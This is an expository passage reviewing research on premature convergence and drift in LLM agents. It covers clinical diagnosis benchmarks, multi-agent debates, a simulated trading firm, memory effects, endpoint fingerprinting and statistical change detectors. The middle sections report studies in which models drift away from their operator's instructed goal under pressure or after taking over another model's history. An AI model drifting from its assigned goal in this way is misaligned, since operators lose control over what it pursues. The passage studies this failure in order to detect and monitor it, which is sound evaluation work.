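An agent can make the same mistake in every run because it has the wrong objective, or because it settles on an interpretation early and stops responding to evidence against it. *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (2026) describes a model that saw two medicines on a patient's list, assumed the patient had HIV, and focused on a cancer associated with HIV. Both medicines are also standard after chemotherapy or a transplant, and a relapsed lymphoma was more likely. In another case, a model stuck to a diagnosis of infection through three rounds, although it had access to molecular data and the patient's main problem was a relapsed bone-marrow disease.

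### What makes convergence premature

The definition from Mehta and Datta requires that early settling prevented a useful revision. To show this, an evaluator needs evidence that the agent had stopped responding to new information, that a serious alternative was still open at that point, and that information available to the agent would have justified changing course.

Feng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Value the Right Evidence?*, give an exact rule for when evidence is sufficient. In their benchmark, a model receives observations about a patient one at a time. After each one, it either waits or submits one of ten candidate diagnoses. Write *C*(*t*) for the set of candidates still compatible with the first *t* observations, and *d* for the correct diagnosis. The evidence becomes sufficient at turn *T*, where

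*T* = the smallest *t* for which *C*(*t*) = {*d*}

A submission before *T* is premature, and a model that still waits at *T* is too slow. This rule counts a lucky guess before *T* as premature, which Mehta and Datta's rule does not.

Speed alone therefore doesn't make convergence premature. The refund agent settles too early if it picks one of a customer's two bookings before anything distinguishes them, but an equally quick choice is efficient if the customer's first message names the destination. An agent may also not need to rule out every alternative before taking a minor, reversible action. *Analytic Abduction* (Pareschi, 2026), a conceptual paper, proposes a threshold for commitment that rises with the stakes.

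An agent can also become more confident about answering without having better grounds. *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act* (2026) put 40 questions to 12 models that could not have known the answers in advance, so the right response was to decline. The models answered 6.5% of the time when they saw only the question, 14.8% when they also saw two prices, and 54.0% when they saw a full panel of data. *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs* (Handler, Bedi and Shah, 2026) removed the correct option from 500 medical exam questions, and five models still chose one of the remaining options 55% to 81% of the time. In both studies the models committed to answers they had no good grounds for, but waiting would not have helped because they would have received no more evidence.

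Repetition doesn't establish prematurity either. Ten identical answers show that the agent is stable, but not when it settled or on what evidence.

### The effect on variance

Premature convergence can lower run-to-run variance, so an alarm triggered by rising variance can miss it. Suppose a customer has two bookings and wants a refund for the second. An agent that considers both picks the right one in 70% of runs, so the variance of its outcomes is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. Another agent always takes the first booking on the list, so it fails every time and its variance is 0. An alarm that triggers when variance exceeds 0.1 would flag the better agent but not the worse one.

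Now suppose the database returns the two bookings in random order. The hasty agent succeeds in half its runs, and its variance rises to 0.25, although it never reconsiders its choice within a run. Premature convergence can therefore lower or raise run-to-run variance, depending on whether the early evidence is the same in every run.

### Comparing hidden states across runs

Mehta and Datta looked for signs of settling inside the model before the runs ended. As a language model processes text, each of its layers represents every token as a long list of numbers, called a hidden state. The lists in Llama-3.1-70B have 8,192 numbers each. The experiment had five steps:

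1. Run the agent ten times on each of 100 HotpotQA questions at a temperature of 0.5. Half of the questions were easy yes-or-no comparisons, and half were hard questions that required several look-ups.
2. Record the hidden state at the last token that the model produces in each step of the run.
3. For each question, compare the hidden states of different runs at the same step. The measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 for two lists that point in the same direction. With ten runs there are 45 pairs, and the similarities are averaged.
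4. When the runs have finished, compute the coefficient of variation of their lengths in steps.
5. Calculate the correlation between similarity and variation in length across the questions.

Questions on which the runs had similar hidden states at step 4 of the run and layer 40 of the model tended to have runs of similar length. The correlation between hidden-state similarity and variability in run length was −0.35 (95% interval −0.51 to −0.16), so similarity accounts for about 12% of the differences in variability between questions. Only 94 questions had enough runs that reached step 4.

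The researchers found this step and layer by scanning 55 combinations, but the result holds after correcting for that search. The correlation was also negative in two other models, Qwen-2.5-72B (−0.65) and Phi-3-Medium (−0.36). On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that need several steps of reasoning, the correlation for Llama was −0.83.

A classifier that used only three partial runs per question predicted which questions would have variable runs, with a mean AUROC of 0.81. This AUROC measures how well the classifier separated variable questions from stable ones, not failed runs from successful ones. It also seems to cover only the most and least variable fifths of questions, because the same series reaches 0.97 with all ten runs, which is the score for separating those two groups. When the researchers included the middle 60% and split all the questions at the median, the same features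 scored 0.73, although another set of features reached 0.85.

Much of the link between similar hidden states and similar behaviour comes from the documents the agent retrieved. Runs that read the same text tend to be alike in both. The similarity of the retrieved texts had a correlation of −0.63 with variation in length. After adjusting for it, the correlation for hidden states was 0.09, indistinguishable from zero. An operator could therefore compare the retrieved texts instead, without access to the model's internals. The link was also absent on hard questions, with a correlation of −0.02, compared with −0.57 on easy ones.

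Hidden states did not separate correct answers from confidently wrong ones. Their mean similarity was 0.903 on 62 questions that the agent nearly always got right and 0.932 on 21 questions where it mostly repeated one wrong answer, and the two groups overlapped. But many of those 21 answers may have been right. In a later experiment on the same questions with a more lenient marking rule, the unmodified agent was consistently wrong on only four. The same doubt applies to the 23 questions that Llama appeared never to answer correctly.

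### An instruction to commit

In that later experiment, Mehta and Datta tried to make the agent settle. They let each run reach step 3 and then continued it under three conditions. The first added no text. The second added an instruction to commit to a strategy, follow it through and not start over. The third added neutral filler of the same length, with an instruction to carry on as usual. Each condition had ten runs on each of the 100 questions.

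| | No added text | Filler | Instruction to commit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variation in run length | 0.112 | 0.132 | 0.095 |
| Hidden-state similarity at step 4 | 0.922 | 0.979 | 0.995 |
| Accuracy | 92.3% | 90.2% | 90.8% |

Runs with the instruction varied 28% less than runs with filler, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. They varied 15% less than runs of the standard agent, which had no added text, but this difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The comparison with the standard agent matters more to an operator, who would not otherwise add filler. More than half of the gap between the instruction and filler arose because variation was higher with filler than with no added text.

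The filler also raised hidden-state similarity, even though run length became more variable. High similarity can therefore mean only that the agent has just read the same words in each run. Accuracy did not improve, and the agent still failed all four questions it had consistently answered wrong. An operator who used such an instruction to make an agent steadier could weaken a variance alarm without preventing any errors. Mehta and Datta advise against its general use because it can reinforce a wrong interpretation.

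### Choosing between two peers

*Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (Choi, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied early settling when the first evidence differs from run to run. A model had to pass simple arithmetic questions to one of two simulated peers. Peer A answered correctly with probability 0.6 and peer B with probability 0.5, but the model didn't know this. Before each choice, it saw how often it had tried each peer and how often that peer had been right. The prompt also included a warning that a peer with few attempts might be underexplored. The researchers did 30 runs of 50 rounds with each model (Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-4 and GPT-5).

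For comparison, they used a standard algorithm called UCB, which at round *t* picks the peer with the higher value of

observed success rate + √(ln *t* / *n*)

where *n* is the number of times it has tried that peer. The second term is large for a peer with few attempts, so the algorithm keeps returning to the less tested one until the evidence against it is strong.

UCB's runs formed a single cluster that favoured the better peer. The language models' runs split into two groups, with nearly all the questions going to peer A in one and to peer B in the other. GPT-5 explored somewhat more than the others but still often stuck with one peer.

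The average selection rate would hide this split, as two made-up agents show:

| | Agent that locks in | Agent that keeps switching |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds given to the better peer | 50 in 18 runs, 0 in 12 runs | about 30 in every run |
| Average selection rate | 60% | 60% |
| Standard deviation between runs | 24.5 rounds | about 3.5 rounds |
| Average number of correct answers | 28 | 28 |

Even the average number of correct answers is the same, so an evaluator has to look at the distribution over runs to see that the first agent stopped learning. An operator who watched only one of its runs would see steady behaviour.

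Ending up with the worse peer isn't proof of a mistake, because 0.6 and 0.5 are hard to tell apart. A selector that tried each peer once and then kept the apparent winner, breaking ties at random, would choose the better one only 55% of the time. Trying each peer 25 times would raise this to about 76% but use up all 50 rounds.

Other settings provide stronger evidence. When peer A's success rate was 0.1 and peer B's was 0.5, Qwen often gave peer A nearly every question, even though trying each peer ten times would reveal a gap that large about 97% of the time. The runs also split between the peers when both had a success rate of 0.5, but in that case the early choice did not affect the expected success rate.

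In a follow-up where the peers had success rates of 0.6 and 0.4, Qwen chose the worse peer in most of the last ten rounds in 50% of runs. This fell to 23.3% of runs when the prompt included the UCB formula, and to zero when an external calculator supplied the UCB scores. The model could evidently act on the evidence once software had worked out which peer to test.

### Premature consensus in groups

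Groups can also settle on an answer too early. Pareschi describes how the first agent to reach a confident conclusion can lead the others to adopt it, whether or not the evidence supports it. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) examines debates, mostly among three, five or seven agents. In a typical debate, the agents answer independently, read each other's answers and reasons, and then revise their answers over at most five rounds.

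The researchers ran 7,300 task instances, of which 3,543 ended with a wrong answer. They used language models to label what had gone wrong in the 3,211 failed debates that lasted more than one round. Premature consensus, in which agents agree too early or follow the majority without checking the answer independently, appeared in 1,913 of these debates (59.6%). This percentage covers only failures, so it doesn't show how common premature consensus is across all debates or how often such a consensus is wrong.

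For comparison, Pitre and colleagues labelled 500 successful debates from six of the eight datasets. They found premature consensus in 20% of these and in 71% of comparable failed debates. However, the prompt used to label the failed debates implied that they had failed, whereas the labelling model wasn't told the outcome of the successful ones.

Another part of the study avoids this problem by using 152 pairs of debates, each with one correct and one incorrect debate on the same question, and hiding the outcomes from the labelling model. The model found premature consensus in 134 of the 304 debates, split almost evenly between correct and incorrect ones. Hindsight or harder questions may therefore explain much of the gap between 20% and 71%. The researchers also trained a classifier on these debates that predicted the start of premature consensus one round ahead with an AUROC of 0.75. Because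 premature consensus was about as common in correct debates as in incorrect ones, the classifier forecasts hasty agreement rather than failure.

Quick agreement is often efficient. Debates that ended after one round were correct 82% of the time, compared with 46% for longer ones. It is more worrying when the group overrides an agent that started with the right answer, which happened in 13.5% of debates. An initially correct minority prevailed in only 5.8%. With seven agents, the figures were 17.7% and 2.5%. Agents' stated confidence also rose more during debates that ended with a wrong answer (by 10.5 points out of 100) than during those that ended with a correct one (by 5.5).

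### A test with late evidence

To show that an agent has converged prematurely, an evaluator has to give it evidence that should change its course and see whether it does. Suitable tasks have early evidence that favours a wrong interpretation and one additional fact that shows which interpretation is correct. The evaluator runs the agent to step *s*, copies its state, and continues from the copy many times, adding the decisive fact to some continuations and neutral text of the same length to others. The evaluator repeats this for several values of *s*, including the start of the run.

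Write *r*(*s*) for the share of runs that end correctly with the fact added at step *s*, and *b*(*s*) for the share with neutral text. Then

openness at step *s* = (*r*(*s*) − *b*(*s*)) / (*r*(0) − *b*(0))

Suppose a fact raises success from 10% to 90% when the agent has it from the start, but only from 10% to 30% when the agent receives it at step 6. Openness at step 6 is the second gain divided by the first, or 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. If the agent remained open to revision, its openness would stay near 1 at every step.

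The evaluator must count runs that finish before step *s* as unrevised, or the results would leave out the hastiest runs. The evaluator should also insert weak or misleading evidence, because otherwise an agent that accepts whatever it read last would get a perfect score. A changed answer is not enough if earlier steps still depend on the wrong interpretation. *DeepRewind* (2026) describes a research agent that records which claims, plans and draft passages depend on each commitment, so it can roll them back together.

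Feng and colleagues controlled the timing of evidence most closely. They tested nine models on 1,050 patient cases, each with about 26 observations. Three other language models had to agree on the turn when the evidence became sufficient. Qwen3-8B submitted an answer before that turn in 99.1% of cases, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash did so in 24.6%. With extended reasoning on, seven models submitted too early in 94% to 99.7% of cases.

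Holding back early submissions until the evidence was sufficient raised accuracy on the affected cases by 29.6 to 48.4 points, depending on the model, so the models would often have improved their answers by waiting. An operator couldn't do this directly, because nobody knows in advance at which turn the evidence will be sufficient.

In 318 cases, researchers inserted misleading evidence early, one turn before there was enough evidence for a diagnosis, or one turn after. Strong misleading evidence shifted the models' beliefs towards the wrong diagnosis even when it was inserted after that point. Models can therefore still be influenced before they submit a diagnosis, perhaps too easily. But the experiment can't show whether a model would revise a diagnosis after submitting it, because submission ended the case. The experiment also had a high noise floor. When the researchers compared repeating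 an old observation with adding irrelevant text, the models' next response differed in 5.5% to 34.4% of comparisons, although neither contained new information.

*AbductionBench* (2026) asked eight models to name the group behind a cyberattack as 15 to 25 pieces of evidence arrived over four to six turns. The models could revise their answer at every turn, but in 78.5% of 400 episodes, each run only once, the model gave the same name throughout. Only seven episodes went from a wrong first answer to a correct last one. The paper attributes this to anchoring on the first evidence. Lack of knowledge is another possible explanation, since the best model was right only 44% of the time. Giving the models all the evidence at the start would help to separate the two explanations.

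*SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the test for agents that use tools. In its versions of τ-bench's airline and shop tasks, tools returned false information that other records contradicted. In one type of fault, a tool reported the wrong option for an ordered item. When the contradicting record appeared before the agent first used the information, the agent still relied on the false option in 15 of 25 runs. When the record appeared later, the agent relied on the false option in 32 of 33 runs, but most of these errors don't show that it ignored the record, because it had already used the information by then. The agent still endorsed the false option at the end of 20 of those 32 runs, which is more telling.

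In another fault, the tool reported that it had changed a reservation when the change had been blocked. In 27 runs, the agent relied on this false report and only later saw the unchanged reservation. In 26 of those runs, the agent no longer endorsed the report by the end. This doesn't show that late evidence works better than early evidence, because the agents decided when to look at the reservation.

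He and colleagues also ran paired versions of the same cases, which give a better estimate of the effect of contrary evidence. When they altered the records to agree with the false information, agents relied on it in all 25 wrong-option pairs, up from 22, and in all 56 blocked-change pairs, up from 47. The contradiction had therefore prevented a net of only 12 errors in 81 pairs. Whether agents looked for evidence also mattered, since removing a cue to reread the reservation raised reliance on the false report from 76 of 115 runs to all 115. The remaining experiment is to randomly assign the step at which a tool-using agent receives the contradiction, which would separate the effect of timing from the agent's choice of when to look.

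## Drift and how to tell it from noise

An agent that ignores a fact late in a run may have settled on an answer too early. It may also have changed during the run and stopped following instructions it followed at the start. Such a change is drift if it lasts and exceeds ordinary run-to-run variance. To detect drift, an evaluator has to compare two samples of behaviour against that variance. To find the cause, the evaluator also has to hold everything except the suspected cause fixed.

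### Three time scales

| Time scale | What may cause the change | What to hold fixed | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within one long run | The growing record of messages and tool results | Model, scaffold, tools, stored memory and the decision itself | The same decision with a short and a long record |
| Across sessions that share memory | What the agent has stored | Model, scaffold, tools and tasks | The same tasks with the stored memory and with neutral memory |
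| Across changes of model, scaffold or tools | The component that changed | Tasks, memory and all other components | The same tasks on the old and new versions |

Suppose the refund agent handles 200 claims in one long run and approves fewer of them towards the end. If the later claims are also weaker, the agent may not have changed. The evaluator therefore has to insert an identical claim at several points, or give the late claims to a copy of the agent with no history. In comparisons across sessions, the neutral memory should be about as long as the real one, because extra text can change behaviour whatever it contains. When a component changes, the old and new versions should run during the same days, since websites and server load change too.

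### Goal drift in a trading simulation

The usual way of measuring drift within a run comes from Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*. They studied goal drift, an agent's tendency to move away from its instructed goal over time. Their agent manages a portfolio for a fictional investment firm. At each step, which represents one quarter, it receives a budget and growth forecasts, can look up each company's emissions, and buys and sells stocks. Its goal is either to maximise profit or minimise carbon emissions. High-emission stocks grow much faster, so the agent can't pursue both goals at once.

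In one experiment, the agent spent 30 quarters reading news articles and emails that favoured the competing goal. These included messages such as a pension fund's complaint about its returns, but no instruction to change goals. In another experiment, the agent had instructions to pursue the competing goal until the firm reached a target, then return to its main goal for the last ten quarters. The temporary phase lasted between 2 and 64 quarters.

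Drift through action concerns what the agent buys. Let φ be the money it invests in stocks that suit its assigned goal, divided by its total budget. Then

drift through action = φ in a baseline run − φ in the test run

with negative values set to zero. The baseline run has no pressure and no temporary goal. If the agent puts 80% of its budget into suitable stocks in the baseline run and 60% in the test run, the score is 0.2.

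Drift through inaction measures what the agent fails to sell after the temporary phase. The score is the share of the final portfolio still in stocks that suited the temporary goal, minus the same share in the baseline run. If an agent ends with 50% of its portfolio in such stocks and the baseline run ends with 5%, the score is 0.45. Both scores range from 0 to 1.

Arike and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, with 20 runs per condition. When the agents were under pressure and the prompt only stated the goal, action scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for a profit goal and from 0.25 to 0.37 for a low-emissions goal. With the profit goal, the two stronger models, Sonnet and GPT-4o, scored above 0.9, while the weaker two scored between 0.5 and 0.6. A more emphatic prompt, which told the agent to ignore the other objective completely, significantly reduced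 drift in every case.

The scores for the simple prompt may overstate the effect of pressure. All baseline runs used the emphatic prompt, so each of these comparisons changed the prompt as well as the pressure. A baseline with the simple prompt and no pressure would separate the two effects.

Setting negative differences to zero also raises the noise floor. Suppose an agent doesn't drift, but the difference in φ between paired runs varies around zero with a standard deviation of 0.10. Half of the differences become zero and the rest are unchanged, so the average score is about 0.04. An average this small is far too low to explain a score of 0.51, but it means a score of 0.03 would be no evidence of drift.

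After a temporary goal, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had an action score of zero in all 240 runs, even after 64 quarters and roughly 90,000 tokens. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 quarters. Inaction scores were consistently higher than action scores. Claude 3.5 Haiku often bought the right stocks but kept the wrong ones, which an operator who checked only new purchases would have missed.

This second experiment may not measure drift. The agent fails because it carries on as before when its instructions require a change, which is closer to premature convergence. Also, all 20 runs for each model and phase length continued from the same recorded temporary phase, so they don't show how much the result depends on that history.

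To find the cause, the researchers replaced the temporary phase with one token repeated to the same length. Most drift scores fell well below their original values, so length alone doesn't explain the drift. When they instead replaced the agent's earlier replies with random strings, drift increased with the number of these replies. They conclude that agents tend to copy the pattern of their own past behaviour, but call the evidence suggestive because most of the correlations behind it were not statistically significant. They also advise against using the simulation to compare future models because it was already too easy for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

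### Drift inherited from another agent

In a further test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet continued a history written by GPT-4o mini, and its action scores rose above zero for the first time. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo et al., 2026) developed this test into a full study of newer models. It tested GPT-5.1, GPT-5-mini, Qwen3-235B, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5, each of the last two with and without extended reasoning, and used GPT-4o mini for comparison. Each trading experiment had ten runs per model.

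Their score describes the portfolio at one moment instead of adding up all past purchases:

drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (suitable investments − unsuitable investments) / total budget

A portfolio with 80% in suitable stocks and 20% in unsuitable ones scores 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.2. An agent's score can return to zero if it corrects itself, which would not be possible if the score were cumulative.

During 30 quarters of pressure to move away from the profit goal, every model except GPT-4o mini showed zero or near-zero drift. Each model then took over from a run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted for 30 quarters, and the pressure continued for ten more. Qwen3-235B and the standard Gemini generally began drifting further as soon as they took over. The reasoning versions of Gemini and Claude usually identified the right goal but struggled to act on it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to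 the assigned goal.

The results were worse when the inherited history included a temporary goal. After a 32-quarter temporary phase, only GPT-5.1 consistently brought its drift score to zero within ten quarters. Most of the other models invested new money correctly but kept the old stocks, even though their instructions told them to use the entire budget, including existing investments.

A model that takes over inherits both the messages and the portfolio, and either could cause a high score. Giving the model the same portfolio with an empty history would separate the two effects. All the models in the pressure experiment also inherited the same GPT-4o mini run, so the ten runs per model show how each model responds to only one drifting history.

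An agent's own history can have the same effect. In another experiment, each model pursued profit for 15 quarters before the researchers edited the instructions to require low emissions. Qwen3-235B and the standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit. The reasoning version of Claude usually switched, as did the GPT and Gemini models.

A short test of whether models obey the system prompt doesn't predict which ones will drift. When a user message directly contradicted the system prompt, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini followed the system prompt in every run. Qwen3-235B came next, yet it was among the models most likely to inherit drift. The Gemini models mostly followed the user in this test, but switched reliably when the system prompt itself changed.

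Menon and colleagues repeated the main experiments in a simulated emergency room, with five runs each, and most models recovered much better there. The assigned goal was to treat insured patients before uninsured ones, while the pressure was to treat the most seriously ill first. An agent that "drifted" was therefore treating the sickest patients first. A goal-drift score measures departure from instructions, which may or may not be harmful depending on the instructions.

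An operator who tests a new model from a blank start may therefore overestimate how well it will do when it takes over work in progress. Comparing early and late parts of one run can also mislead. *ContextEcho* (2026) examined 57 real coding sessions for persona drift, a departure from a model's usual manner as an assistant. The drift could already be present at the earliest point measured and then persist. In that case, comparing the agent with a fresh copy would reveal drift that a comparison within the session would largely miss.

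### Memory carried between sessions

*Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (Dabas, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether stored preferences affect unrelated decisions. For example, an agent that remembers that a user is careful with money might choose a cheap setting for a tool when cost should not matter. Across 105 scenarios and eight models, such memories degraded the settings in 38% to 83% of cases, compared with 5% to 12% for neutral memories. The rate for neutral memories is the noise floor, and the large gap above it shows that the content of the memories caused the additional degradation.

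The researchers refined the scenarios repeatedly to stress-test the models, so the rates don't estimate how often this happens in ordinary use. They also gave the agents ready-made memories instead of letting them accumulate. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) describes one way harmful memories could build up. An agent that repeatedly summarises its notes loses detail each time, so "prefers an aisle seat on long flights" might become "prefers aisle seats" and eventually "always book an aisle seat".

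Clearing an agent's memory helps to locate the cause of drift. In *Layered Mutability* (2026), an agent had changed its description of itself and accumulated 50 memories. Restoring the original description left its behaviour almost as far from the baseline as before, possibly because the memories remained. The paper also notes that clearing the memories as well would be a limited test, because commercial models keep nothing between calls. Once an evaluator restores the instructions and empties the memory, the model receives exactly the original input, so any remaining difference should be sampling noise.

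A full reset can help an operator locate the cause of drift. If the refund agent returns to normal after the reset, the cause was in its memory or instructions. If its behaviour on the same tasks still differs from normal by more than the noise floor, the operator should look for a change in the model, the service or the tools.

### The Agent Stability Index

Rath proposes a single number for drift over months of use, the Agent Stability Index. It combines twelve measures in four groups:

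| Group | Weight | Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Response consistency | 0.30 | Similarity of answers to equivalent inputs; similarity of reasoning; match between confidence and accuracy |
| Tool use | 0.25 | Choice of tools; order of tools; settings passed to them |
| Coordination between agents | 0.25 | Rate of agreement; messages needed to hand over a task; whether each agent keeps to its role |
| Behavioural boundaries | 0.20 | Variation in answer length; new kinds of error; rate of human intervention |

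Each measure runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means perfect stability. The index averages the three measures in each group, multiplies each average by its weight and adds the results. It uses a window of the last 50 interactions and raises an alarm when it stays below 0.75 for three windows in a row.

Averaging can hide a serious change in one area. Suppose all three measures of tool use fell to 0 while everything else stayed perfect. The index would be 0.30 + 0 + 0.25 + 0.20 = 0.75, and there would be no alarm because the index must be below 0.75 to trigger one. Three consecutive windows also provide less confirmation than they seem to. If the window moves forward one interaction at a time, they share 48 of their 50 interactions.

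All the results come from 847 simulated workflows with synthetic correctness labels. Detectable drift began after a median of 73 interactions, and systems with a low index succeeded in 50.6% of tasks, compared with 87.3% for stable ones. The paper's "observation windows" of up to 18 months are also simulated, which is easy to miss.

A simulation can show that the index is computable and how its alarm responds to an assumed pattern of decline, but not how often real agents drift, how quickly, or whether a low index predicts failure, because those results depend on what the simulation assumes. Some of the reported effects are partly built into the index. Drifted systems needed about three times as much human intervention as stable ones, but the rate of human intervention is one of the index's twelve measures. To validate the index, an operator would first have to compute it for an unchanged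 deployed agent and count the false alarms, then see how it responds to known changes.

### Unstable model endpoints

An endpoint is the address through which a provider serves a model. Its behaviour can change without notice when the provider updates software or moves to other hardware. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that monitors endpoints for such changes. Most of the authors work at Project VAIL, the company that runs the system.

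At regular intervals, the system sends 800 short requests from a fixed set of prompts and converts the answers into lists of numbers. Each set of answers is a fingerprint. To compare two fingerprints, the system calculates

energy distance = 2 × distance between the fingerprints − distance within the first − distance within the second

where each term is an average over pairs of answers. Like the discrepancy that Raj and colleagues use for routes, this subtracts the variation that would have occurred anyway. The system then pools the answers to each prompt and reshuffles them into two groups many times. The share of reshuffles with a distance at least as large as the real one shows how easily chance could have produced it. The system accumulates this evidence over successive fingerprints and reports a change when the total crosses a threshold.

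In controlled tests, the researchers changed a model's family, version, serving software, numerical precision or temperature. The next fingerprint showed the change every time except when the temperature fell from 0.7 to 0.6, which took 18 fingerprints to detect. With hourly fingerprints of 800 requests each, that is 18 hours and 14,400 requests.

When the system monitored different providers of the model Kimi-K2 in November 2025, almost every fingerprint from one provider, DeepInfra, triggered a change report. The endpoint run by Moonshot, the model's developer, triggered none. Leshin and colleagues acknowledge that varying server load can make it hard to tell a change from an endpoint that is always somewhat unstable. Reshuffling the answers doesn't solve this problem, because if one fingerprint comes from a busy server and the next from a quiet one, the test can correctly find a difference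 without any lasting change. To find lasting drift, an operator needs a noise floor based on many fingerprints taken at different times.

Detecting a real change in behaviour doesn't identify its cause. *Who Is Behind the Harness?* (2026) points out that evidence about any one of a model's family, version, endpoint or routing doesn't establish the others. The cause has to be confirmed from another source. For example, the provider Parasail confirmed that a change detected in December 2025 followed a hardware failure.

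*Misbehaving Agents & The Impacts of Extreme Instability*, a company post by Project VAIL, connects unstable endpoints with unstable agents. The company chose two groups of providers, each including one endpoint with extremely unstable fingerprints. It repeatedly asked the models, at temperature zero, whether they needed an external reference to answer a question. These endpoints changed their yes-or-no answers more often than the others in their groups.

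This evidence is observational and comes from a company whose product detects the problem. The yes-or-no question stands in for an agent's choice of tool, but no agent used a tool and the company did not measure task failure. Both measures also record variation in the same endpoint's output, so some association between them is expected.

One of the company's measures, the share of consecutive answers that differ, also reflects variance more than drift. Suppose an endpoint answers the same question 100 times. If it says yes 50 times and then no 50 times, its behaviour has changed completely, but only one of the 99 consecutive pairs differs. If it instead picks yes or no at random each time, with equal probability, it hasn't drifted, but about half of the pairs differ.

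### A change detector, run by run

An operator who marks each run as a success or a failure can use a simpler detector. Suppose the refund agent's success rate has been 0.90 and the operator wants to know if it falls to 0.80. Each new run is evidence for one rate or the other, and the logarithm of the ratio of its probabilities measures how strong that evidence is:

- A success adds ln(0.80/0.90) = −0.118 to the score.
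- A failure adds ln(0.20/0.10) = +0.693.

The score starts at zero, and the operator resets it to zero whenever it would become negative. Without the reset, a long good period would build up a large negative score that a later decline would first have to cancel. An alarm goes off when the score reaches a chosen threshold. This is the cumulative sum method, or CUSUM, which *Many Steps into One* (2026) traces to work by Page in 1954.

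If the success rate is still 0.90, the average change per run before any reset is

0.90 × (−0.118) + 0.10 × 0.693 = −0.037

so the score tends to stay near zero. If the rate has fallen to 0.80, the average change is

0.80 × (−0.118) + 0.20 × 0.693 = +0.044

so the score tends to rise. With a threshold of 3, the alarm takes roughly 3/0.044 = 68 runs. During those runs the agent fails about 14 times, compared with about 7 if nothing had changed. The resets shorten the average delay to about 53 runs, because the score can't fall below zero when the agent has a lucky streak.

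A higher threshold reduces false alarms but takes longer to reach:

| Threshold | Delay by simple division | Average delay with resets | Average runs between false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 45 runs | about 32 | about 180 |
| 3 | 68 runs | about 53 | about 630 |
| 4 | 90 runs | about 75 | about 1,900 |
| 5 | 113 runs | about 98 | about 5,400 |

Raising the threshold by one point adds about 22 runs to the delay but makes false alarms about three times rarer. At 100 runs a day, a threshold of 3 gives a false alarm about once a week, and a threshold of 5 gives one about every eight weeks. The longer delay is worthwhile if failures do little harm, but may not be if each failure is a wrong payment.

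Smaller declines are much harder to detect. If the success rate falls to 0.87, the score still tends to fall, by an average of 0.012 per run, so only an unlucky streak will trigger the alarm. The operator can recalculate the two steps for a rate of 0.87, but the score then rises by only 0.0046 per run on average after the change. Dividing the alarm threshold by that rise gives a delay of about 650 runs, nearly ten times the delay for a decline about three times as large.

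The table also assumes that the operator knows the baseline rate. An estimate from 100 runs has a standard error of 3 percentage points. If the true rate was 0.87 all along, an unchanged agent would cause false alarms much more often than the table shows. The table further assumes that runs are independent, which is not true of agents with shared memory, because one bad note can cause several failures in a row. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) therefore suggests monitoring whether behaviour has changed given what came before, which requires a model of how runs depend on each other.

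Some deployments end before a detector can respond. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) replayed recorded agent runs in sequences of eight tasks, with a detector that looked for a rise in the rate of safety violations from 5% to 50%. The detector stopped 31 sequences after an average of 2.68 tasks, but another 17 ended before any alarm. The average leaves out those 17, so it makes the detector look faster than it was. A single violation adds only ln(0.50/0.05) = 2.30 to the score, which is below the alarm threshold of 2.9957, so the detector can't stop an agent before its second violation.

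### What a fixed set of tasks can miss

Operators often run a drift detector on a fixed set of test tasks with known answers, so that a decline in performance is easier to attribute to the agent than to a change in the tasks. But the detector can only respond to changes that affect the agent's performance on those tasks.

Anthropic has published two accounts of declines that its tests missed. One, *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), describes three faults in its serving systems during August and September 2025. The first fault initially sent 0.8% of requests for the model Sonnet 4 to the wrong servers. If each run were a single request and every misrouted request failed, a baseline success rate of 0.90 would fall only to 0.893. Even with the resets, a detector designed for exactly that drop would need more than 7,000 runs on average to reach a threshold of 3.

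The fault also affected users unevenly, which the average did not show. Once a user's request went to a wrong server, later requests in the same conversation were likely to go there too. A change in how Anthropic distributed traffic raised the affected share to 16% in the worst hour. The company acknowledges that it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations and that its tests missed what users were reporting, partly because the model often recovered from isolated mistakes. It now plans to run quality tests continuously on its live systems.

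The other account, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, covers its coding agent in March and April 2026. The model stayed the same, but three changes to the software around it made the agent worse. One was a bug that affected only sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. After the idle period, the software deleted the agent's earlier reasoning at every turn, which made the agent forgetful and repetitive. An evaluator can't trigger this bug by repeating a test that runs each task without a break.

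Another change was an instruction to keep answers short. Several weeks of internal testing found no decline, but one test in a broader set run later showed a 3% drop. The three changes affected different users at different times, so their combined effect looked like a vague and inconsistent decline. Anthropic now intends to run a broad set of tests for every change to the instructions and to remove lines one at a time to measure their effects.

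Results in real use can also decline when the agent hasn't changed. Suppose the refund agent handles 95% of simple claims correctly but only 60% of claims that involve two bookings. If two-booking claims rise from 10% to 40% of all requests, the overall success rate falls from 91.5% to 81%, and customers receive about twice as many wrong decisions. A fixed set of tasks would correctly show no change, because the agent behaves as before on each kind of claim.

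An operator needs a fixed set of tasks to check whether the agent has changed. To check whether its work has become worse, people should grade a regular random sample of its responses to real requests. If the success rate falls only on real requests, the operator should compare similar requests from before and after the fall. A lower success rate on similar requests points to drift that the fixed tasks missed, while an unchanged rate on each kind of request points to a change in what customers ask for.

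## Whether rising variance announces a breakdown

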